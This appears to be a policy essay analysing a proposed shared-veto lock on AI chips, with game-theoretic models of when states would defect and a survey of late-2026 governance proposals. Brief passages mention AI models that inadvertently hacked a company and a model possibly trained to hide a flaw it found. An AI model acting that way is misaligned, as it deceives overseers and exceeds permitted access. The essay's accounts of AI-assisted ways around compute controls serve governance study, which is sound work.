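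The lock is less vulnerable to future code-breaking than encrypted messages are. A spy can record a message today and decrypt it years later, but a forged licence is of no use to A if it has already expired. The blocs are safe as long as they change the algorithm before A can break it.

### Finding flaws in firmware and proving their absence

A's AI might also look for mistakes in how programmers implemented the mathematics, rather than flaws in the mathematics itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its researchers gave it, including several major cryptographic libraries.

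Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models also found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026, and the NSA recommended them the same day.

A licence check should be much easier to defend than PHP. It can be a small program that does one thing, and the blocs can examine it for as long as they like before the first chip leaves the factory. They can also use AI to search for mistakes before A has a reason to hide any.

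The defenders' best tool is formal verification, which can permanently rule out a whole class of mistakes. It used to be too slow for most software. The proof for the seL4 kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic ran the project with a partner called Theorem.

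These proofs cover narrower properties than the blocs would need. One proof, for a library used with RISC-V chips, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The blocs would want to prove that a chip's allowance never rises unless the required parties have signed a valid licence, that the chip does no work once its allowance is used up, and that nothing except a missing licence can stop the chip.

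If such a proof is correct, a more capable AI cannot find a counterexample, so A would have to look for something the proof does not cover, such as a way to forge signatures. Confidence in a signature algorithm may fall each time a better model examines it.

Who wrote the proof does not matter much either. B and C can use their own copies of a small checking program to check a proof written by A's AI. They would still need experts to make sure the proof answers the right question. Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such proofs are very sensitive to how people state the theorem.

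### Physical attacks and attacks on the signatories

Better AI would probably make it cheaper to open chips, but A would still have to open each one separately. Suppose AI raised A's success rate from 20 to 90 per cent and robots ran 5,000 workbenches instead of 500. With the invented numbers used earlier, A would free 200,000 chips in about six weeks instead of five and a half years. Much of this speedup depends on machines that A would have to build first. Petrie also points out that most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the features on leading chips.

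B's and C's signing offices may be easier targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). B and C should expect a more serious attack from a model that a hostile state deliberately directs at them.

If A controlled the computer that prepares a batch of licences, it might get officials to sign something other than what they saw on the screen, without having to steal a key. B could prepare each batch on several disconnected computers from different makers and have people compare the results. Requiring several officials to meet in person would also make it harder for A to deceive them with forged orders or an imitation of a colleague's voice.

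Having both B and C sign helps less if they use the same equipment. In the earlier example, A had a 1 in 100 chance of stealing each key in a given year, so its chance of getting both was 1 in 10,000. If B and C bought the same model of security module and one flaw opened both, the chance would be close to 1 in 100. They should therefore use modules with different designs, even if one design seems slightly better.

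### When only the leader escapes

Aarne and Petrie worry most about a one-sided failure, in which one state secretly finds a way to free a very large number of chips while the lock still binds everyone else. That state can then use its veto to stop the others from changing the rules. The others might take drastic action to prevent it from becoming dominant. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a failure could make this kind of agreement unacceptable to many important states.

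Suppose A holds 800,000 of the million chips, B and C hold 100,000 each, and the rules cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A's AI finds a flaw in the code that checks licences. A can exploit it without opening an enclosure, so inspectors find no damage. For a while, A keeps requesting licences as usual but secretly trains models above the cap. Using all its chips, A would need about three weeks to match the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026.

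Later, A stops signing for B and C. What happens to their chips depends on how many signatures are needed to extend the current licences and rules.

| Signatures needed for an extension | One-month licence | Three-month licence |
|---|---|---|
| Three | B's and C's chips stop within a month of A's last signature | Their chips stop within three months |
| Two | B and C keep each other's chips running by signing every month | They do the same every three months |
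| One | B and C can each extend alone every month | They can each extend alone every three months |

In the first row, A ends up with the only large stock of working chips. The longer licence does not guarantee B and C more time, because A chooses when to act. If A keeps its plan secret and refuses on the day the licences expire, B and C get no warning with either licence length.

The blocs could guarantee some warning by renewing early. If they renewed three-month licences every month, B and C would always have at least two months left on their licences when A refused. One-month licences renewed every week would leave about three weeks. However, A would have the same reserve if B and C refused to sign for its chips. In two months, A could complete 14 runs at the cap, even without breaking the lock.

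It would be better to give the leader shorter licences. A's research chips could run on one-week licences, while B's and C's ran on three-month licences renewed monthly. A might object that this is unfair, but the agreement exists mainly to bind A, and B and C are too far behind to gain as much from a few weeks of unlicensed work.

In the second and third rows, A cannot shut down its rivals, but B and C are still subject to the 10^26 cap because all three blocs must agree to loosen the rules. The rule that best protects B and C from a shutdown also constrains A the least, since A could extend its own licences too.

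A could also block a repair. New firmware needs its signature, and A has no reason to approve an update that removes its way around the lock. If one signature is enough for an extension, A can also keep the faulty version valid on its own chips. If all three have to sign, B and C can let the faulty version expire, but this helps only if they find the flaw before A has used it to take full control of its chips. Shorter firmware lifetimes help to remove faulty versions but leave B and C less protected against a sudden refusal to sign.

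The blocs could add an exit clause under which B's and C's chips accept new rules from those two alone if no signature from A arrives for, say, 30 days. But B controls what reaches its own chips, so it could discard A's signatures for a month, and the chips could not distinguish this from a refusal by A. The clause would therefore let B and C leave together whenever they liked, after a short delay. A might accept that while its lead was large, but probably not if B and C were close behind.

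The failure remains one-sided only while A alone can exploit the flaw. If B and C find it too, they can unlock their own chips, and the agreement then binds nobody. Aarne and Petrie expect this to take B and C some time. They therefore see an advantage in agreements that only verify what states do, because B's and C's chips would have no lock to remove and they could respond as soon as they caught A cheating. But such an agreement would not give B and C a veto over A's chips.

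### Sharing AI models for defence

B and C would be safer if they could test the lock with AI as good as A's. At HAWK's price of about $100,000 for an attack, they could afford thousands of searches, so access to the best models would be a bigger obstacle than money.

Companies already ration that access. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These precautions are sensible because a model that can find flaws in the lock can also find them in A's banks and weapons, but they also mean a rival state would be among the last to get full access.

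A has the most reason to share its best model before the agreement begins, when it wants B and C to trust the lock. The three blocs could run the model in a guarded facility, give it the complete design and watch it search for flaws. They could then repair any flaws it found before making the chips.

B and C would learn less if A's model found no flaws than if it found one. A might have trained the model to overlook a certain flaw, or kept a stronger model for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries with unreleased models, so outsiders could not have repeated the search with the same models. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent. Such reports would help honest researchers, but B and C could not easily check one from A.

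B and C could check some kinds of result without trusting A. These include proofs, as explained above, and complete attacks, because anybody can run an attack and see whether it produces a valid licence. Green notes that this made the HAWK result easy to confirm. Subtler results are harder to check. Claude took a week to find its improved attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. B and C might receive many possible flaws from an AI search and not know in time which ones are real.

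Sharing would narrow the gap most if the blocs used A's models to write proofs and find flaws before production. It would help less once A was dominant and could stop sharing. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). B and C would need to build their own ability to defend the lock while they still had A's help.

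### The race between the lock and the leader

The lock might also slow A's progress toward AI good enough to break the lock. How much time this gains depends on whether A's progress comes from more chips or better algorithms, because the lock limits only the chips.

Suppose that A's AI could break the lock if its training had the benefit of M times as much computation as it has when the lock takes effect. Better algorithms make training g times more efficient each year, and without a lock, A's largest training runs also grow c-fold a year. The time A needs is then

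- ln(M) / ln(c × g) years without the lock
- ln(M) / ln(g) years if the lock keeps training runs at their current size.

The table uses an invented value of 100 for M and sets c at 2.6, Epoch AI's figure for the growth of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Without the lock | With the lock | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 7 months |

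At g = 3, the three-year replacement cycle would let the blocs introduce a stronger lock before A's AI could break the old one, provided A kept buying locked chips. At g = 10, the lock would still delay A, but A would break it about a year before the replacement.

B and C could keep A from training a better attacker by stopping all of its training, but they probably could not keep it from searching for flaws with a model it already has. If the whole $100,000 for the HAWK attack had been spent on chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would have paid for about 800 chips for 60 hours. A could run such a search on a small cluster that the rules permit, or on 800 old chips hidden in a building that looks like a hospital from above.

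The blocs also have to allow for how capable A's AI will be when the lock is in place, which by the earlier estimate will not be before about September 2030. A test with today's best models would miss at least three and a half years of progress. The blocs could repeat the test just before signing, but by then they could change only the firmware, not the circuits. This is a strong reason to use proofs and hash-based signatures from the start, even if they make the chips somewhat more expensive. A more capable AI would then have fewer ways to unlock every chip at once, and A might have to open its chips one by one or take the keys from B and C.

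## Judging whether states would sign and stay bound

B and C can stop A's chips only if A has first agreed to install chips that need signatures from B and C. The lock therefore depends on two decisions by A. A has to sign while it could still race ahead alone, and it has to stay in the agreement later, when it may have found a way out.

### A model of when to leave

Aarne and Petrie model the second decision as a game between two equal states or blocs that have an agreement on AI. Either side can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side notices a breach, the agreement collapses and both race for dominance. The model has four quantities:

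- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- Winning the race is worth U(W), so U(W) = 2 means that a state values dominance twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

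On average, leaving first is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Staying is better as long as this is below 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main case, the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5 and the probability of doom, P(doom), is 0.1. A state then gains by leaving only if its chance of winning after it defects, P(W|D), is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. They think chip-based verification could expose cheating quickly enough to make such a high chance very unlikely.

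Both inputs are judgement calls. A state that valued resources in proportion to their amount would put U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it held under the agreement, while a state content with what it has would put it near 1. The 10 per cent risk is adapted from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future in general, and because the researchers probably didn't count disasters such as a war over AI.

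The result is sensitive to these choices. If U(W) is 2 and the risk stays at 10 per cent, the limit drops to 0.56. The risk would have to rise to about 33 per cent to bring the limit back to 0.75.

The paper also misstates the level of P(doom) above which a state never gains by leaving, however good its odds of winning. It gives 1/U(W), but the inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). The two agree when U(W) is 2, but the correct threshold is 33 per cent instead of 67 when U(W) is 1.5, and 67 per cent instead of 33 when U(W) is 3. The printed formula therefore makes agreements between very ambitious states look safer than they are.

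### When one side is far ahead

A shared veto is mainly meant for unequal rivals. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a leader has better odds of winning, and suggest that even a state with an 80 per cent chance might join, given plausible values. With the values in their main case, it would not join, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is greater than 1. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent.

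The same inequality covers larger leads, which they do not work through. The table applies it to those leads and shows how likely the leader must think catastrophe is for staying to be the better choice.

| Leader's chance of winning if it leaves | U(W) = 1.5 | U(W) = 2 | U(W) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | It stays at any risk | Above 0 per cent | Above 33 per cent |
| 75 per cent | Above 11 per cent | Above 33 per cent | Above 56 per cent |
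| 90 per cent | Above 26 per cent | Above 44 per cent | Above 63 per cent |

If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it stays in the agreement only if it is far more worried about catastrophe than the median researcher in the survey. B and C have a 10 per cent chance between them, so they would stay even if a race carried no risk of catastrophe, unless winning were worth more than ten times as much as the agreement.

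The table assumes that the agreement is worth 1 to A, which Aarne and Petrie describe as a very equal deal. They suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to make it worth more, and their inequality indicates how large these would have to be. If each side values resources in proportion to their amount, and A holds a share s of the total under the agreement, then winning everything is worth 1/s times as much to A as the agreement. A therefore stays if s is greater than (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). With a 10 per cent risk and a 90 per cent chance of winning, A needs more than 81 per cent of the total, and B and C together need more than 9 per cent. Any deal that gives A between 81 and 91 per cent suits both sides, but an equal split would give A too little. B and C would do better to ask for guaranteed access and a modest share than for parity.

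A's odds also change once it signs. Before signing, it can choose an open race on unlocked chips, which it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. After it has moved its work to locked chips, B and C can respond to its departure by withholding their key signatures, leaving A with whatever unlocked chips it can find. If that cuts its chance to 60 per cent, leaving is worth only 0.81 and A stays. The lock makes A's promise believable because breaking it would lower A's chance of winning, but that is also a reason for A not to sign.

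A can choose when to leave, so the agreement has to hold even when A's odds of success are best. Odds of 60 per cent in most years offer little reassurance if they rise to 90 per cent in the year A's AI finds a way around the lock.

### What the model leaves out

Treating defeat as being as bad as extinction makes leaving look less attractive than it is. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in their main case falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Victory can also be partial, and a state might leave to gain a lasting economic advantage without expecting to dominate anyone.

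A state with a large lead can also reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving up part of that lead to proceed more carefully. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With U(W) at 1.5, leaving is worth 1.08. If slowing down lowers A's chance of winning to 85 per cent but halves the risk, leaving is worth 1.15. Aarne and Petrie mention this trade-off but think it matters little in the cases that interest them most. It matters more for an unequal pair, since only the leader has a lead to give up.

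The model also leaves out time, since it has only one decision and one kind of breach. In practice, the blocs would renew licences for years and argue over many smaller offences, from a refused inspection to private research on defeating the lock. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a while. But the discovery of one secret data centre would leave everybody wondering whether there were others.

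The model also assumes that each state has one fixed set of preferences. In reality, A's companies, armed forces and voters would value winning differently, and an election could bring in a government that values it more, raising U(W) from 1.5 to 2. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, that change alone lowers the limit from 0.74 to 0.56.

An agreement that suits everybody could still end if one side wrongly believes the other is about to leave. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but each would rather defect than be left cooperating alone. If whoever leaves first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, then in Aarne and Petrie's main case leaving first is worth 0.95 and leaving second only 0.41. B should then stay only if it thinks there is less than a 9 per cent chance that A is about to leave. If the first to leave has a 60 per cent chance of winning,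 that threshold rises to 41 per cent. Faster detection reduces the fear of being left behind because it shortens the head start.

Vice President JD Vance has voiced the same worry. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too (quoted in Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*).

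### Verifying compliance or enforcing the rules

The blocs could use special chips only to verify what each has been doing, and retaliate by other means if one of them cheats. Or the chips could enforce the rules directly, as in a shared veto. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as it deals with the risks that led states to sign it.

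Their main reason is the one-sided failure described earlier, which would push P(W|D) far above 0.5. With verification alone, B and C can drop the restrictions as soon as they catch A cheating, so A gains only a small head start and P(W|D) stays near 0.5.

Under a verification agreement, all sides would hold large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for whatever the agreement had banned. A breakdown could therefore start a very fast and dangerous race. In the model, this danger discourages states from leaving, but it also makes an accidental breakdown worse.

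Binding rules do better when A could gain a permanent advantage or do catastrophic damage by breaking the rules briefly, before anyone responded. The threat of retaliation would not help then, and only a lock could prevent the breach. Aarne and Petrie considered such a scenario implausible in April 2025, because verification in almost real time would leave A perhaps only hours to act. That still seems right for training, since A needs 17 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips, and more than three days on all one million.

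State A could complete a burst of model use faster than a burst of training. One model took about 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK, and A might run thousands of such searches at once against B's and C's military networks. B and C might detect the breach within an hour and still take weeks to agree on a response. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue for prevention on similar grounds, because they think penalties are of little use after a catastrophe.

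The case for verification also weakens when one side is far ahead, because a rival that cannot catch up gains less from being free to respond. The next table applies the model to both situations, with U(W) at 1.5, P(doom) at 0.1 and invented chances of winning. A leaves if the value is above 1.

| What A faces when it leaves | Value of leaving if the rivals are equal | Value of leaving if A is far ahead |
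|---|---|---|
| The others can only verify and retaliate | 0.74 (55 per cent chance of winning) | 1.22 (90 per cent) |
| The lock holds | 0.68 (50 per cent) | 0.81 (60 per cent) |
| A has secretly broken the lock | 1.15 (85 per cent) | 1.31 (97 per cent) |

Verification is enough between states of similar strength, and a lock mainly adds a new way for the agreement to fail. When A is far ahead, B and C can use verification to detect that A has left, but it gives A little reason to stay. A lock can hold A to the agreement until A breaks the lock. Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification is therefore sound for rivals of similar strength, but not when one state is dominant.

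The blocs could combine the two approaches. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block all training of the most dangerous kinds of model, while states share verified test results for other powerful models.

Verification alone is not ready either. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their judgement rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites. They also note that better verification can make new deals politically possible. For example, new ways of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

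### Refusing to sign or sabotaging a data centre

B and C might be able to restrain A without any lock. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might start with spying, then get insiders to tamper with the training data, hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. This threat should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, with no need for a treaty.

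| | Sabotage | Shared veto |
|---|---|---|
| What B and C need first | Spies, hackers or missiles | A's consent, and several years to replace old chips |
| Which chips they can stop | Any they can find and reach | Locked chips, wherever they are |
| What happens to the chips | They may be damaged beyond repair | They stay idle until all three blocs sign |
| How A might escape | By hiding or defending its data centres | By breaking the lock or making chips without it |
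| Main danger | Retaliation and war | Deadlock and extortion |

In an ordinary dispute, the veto is much easier to use than sabotage. If A, a nuclear power, withheld a model, C would be very unlikely to bomb A's data centre but might well refuse to renew a licence. C also doesn't need to know what A is training or where, because A has to ask for permission. Sabotage requires good intelligence, and a mistake could destroy a site that was only serving customers.

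Sabotage has the advantage that A cannot opt out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A's AI might learn to stop hackers and find spies, but missile strikes would remain a threat for longer, perhaps even after the lock had stopped working.

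The evidence that states would carry out the threat is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm built to covertly sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If a government might not carry out such a threat against a weaker state, it is even less likely to do so against a stronger one.

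The two approaches can support each other. If B and C have a 30 per cent chance of disabling A's project when A races alone, A's chance of winning falls from 90 to 63 per cent. In the main case, this lowers the value of racing from 1.22 to 0.85, so A would rather sign. Once A has signed, B and C can use the veto as a milder first response and keep sabotage in reserve in case the lock fails. Hendrycks and colleagues list "joint off-switches" among the ways to make the standoff they describe more stable, though they don't say how such a switch would work.

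They are sceptical of treaties that rely on goodwill. They think a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. A lock partly answers this objection because it does not rely on A's goodwill from day to day, but A must still decide to install it.

### What each side gains and gives up

For A, the main benefit of signing is that its rivals would have less reason to attack while they still can. A could also slow down for safety without worrying that B or C would overtake it, because their chips would need its signature too. If A lost its lead anyway, it could still veto the new leader's large training runs.

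But A also gives up some control over its most valuable technology, and B or C might abuse their vetoes. This objection is strongest if A considers its rivals' governments dangerous. Anthropic argues in an essay on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power. A government that accepts this argument is unlikely to let a one-party state veto its companies' large training runs.

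A could also offer a smaller concession, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. A would promise not to develop technology that undermines its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy other powerful offensive weapons, and would otherwise keep its lead. Leading states would greatly prefer this, but verifying it could mean monitoring a country's entire research system for weapons nobody has yet imagined. By the time such a weapon appeared, lagging states might be too weak to object. They therefore have reason to push early, while they have leverage, for a veto or another arrangement that preserves the balance of power.

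B and C gain a veto over A's large training runs, and they give up less than A does by accepting the lock because they are less likely to win a race. In the model's main case, racing with a 10 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.14 to them. If an honest lock is worth 1 and a secretly broken one is worth 0, they should sign even if they think there is an 86 per cent chance that A has broken it.

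In the running example, B and C would give up the option of interfering while A pulls ahead. If they could instead use sanctions or sabotage to get a result worth 0.6, they should sign only if they think the chance of a broken lock is below 40 per cent. The stronger B and C are when they negotiate, the more proof they should demand that the lock will hold. B might also refuse to sign because it expects to catch up with chips of its own, in which case the agreement could keep it in second place.

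Smaller states would gain mostly through access. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues from a Global South perspective for safeguards built into chips and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips. His proposal centres on chips that prove what they are running, so that countries without large data centres can keep using open models safely. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, but the views in the paper are his own.

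### What governments and companies were asking for in late 2026

Demand for a way to slow AI rose sharply in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading American developers increasingly saw a need to slow down, but that none could risk doing so alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from lab employees that month, makes the same point about countries. It asks the US government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asks for such tools to be prepared, not for a slowdown now.

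The letter does not name the tools. The newsletter amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, interprets the request as one for technology that lets the two countries check each other's AI development. Shared keys would also fit the wording, but nothing in it favors them over other tools.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The plan would let the US government block risky training, giving a single state a veto. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

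In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. On 6 December he wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the freeze would have to be verifiable. Verification is meant to satisfy Amodei's condition, which does not require either country to hold a key to the other's chips.

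At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither proposal covers control over chips.

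The two leading AI powers have agreed on much less. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Within a week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

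In the United States, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The American government has nevertheless shown that it can stop a model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government veto over AI is therefore no longer far-fetched in Washington, though sharing that veto with a rival would be a much bigger step.

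| Who | What they ask for or have agreed | Shared keys? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | An international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Not specified |
| Amodei | American legislation, and coordination with China | No |
| Guterres | A multilateral framework with independent oversight | No |
| American and Chinese governments | A dialogue and an incident channel | No |
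| Scher and colleagues | Limits on computing power, with American and Chinese inspectors who both approve certain runs | No, the inspectors approve in writing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Joint off-switches to support deterrence | Possibly, but they give no design |
| Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse | Chips whose rules change only if a quorum of parties signs off | Yes |

The table contains only one clear request for shared keys, from two people writing in a personal capacity, one of whom helped write the flexHEG reports. No government appears to have publicly asked for a multilateral lock by early December 2026; the American Chip Security Act would serve one state's export controls. The closest thing to official support is from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which commissioned the series that includes Aarne and Petrie's paper, but funding a study falls far short of offering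 to install what it describes. Aarne and Petrie think major governments would have to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear technology before they adopted anything similar.

The American think tank IFP recommends the smaller step of using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. This would suit governments that have not decided whether they want an agreement. It would also give Chinese and American engineers a reason to start examining the same hardware. They would have to do this for years before either country could trust a lock on its own chips.
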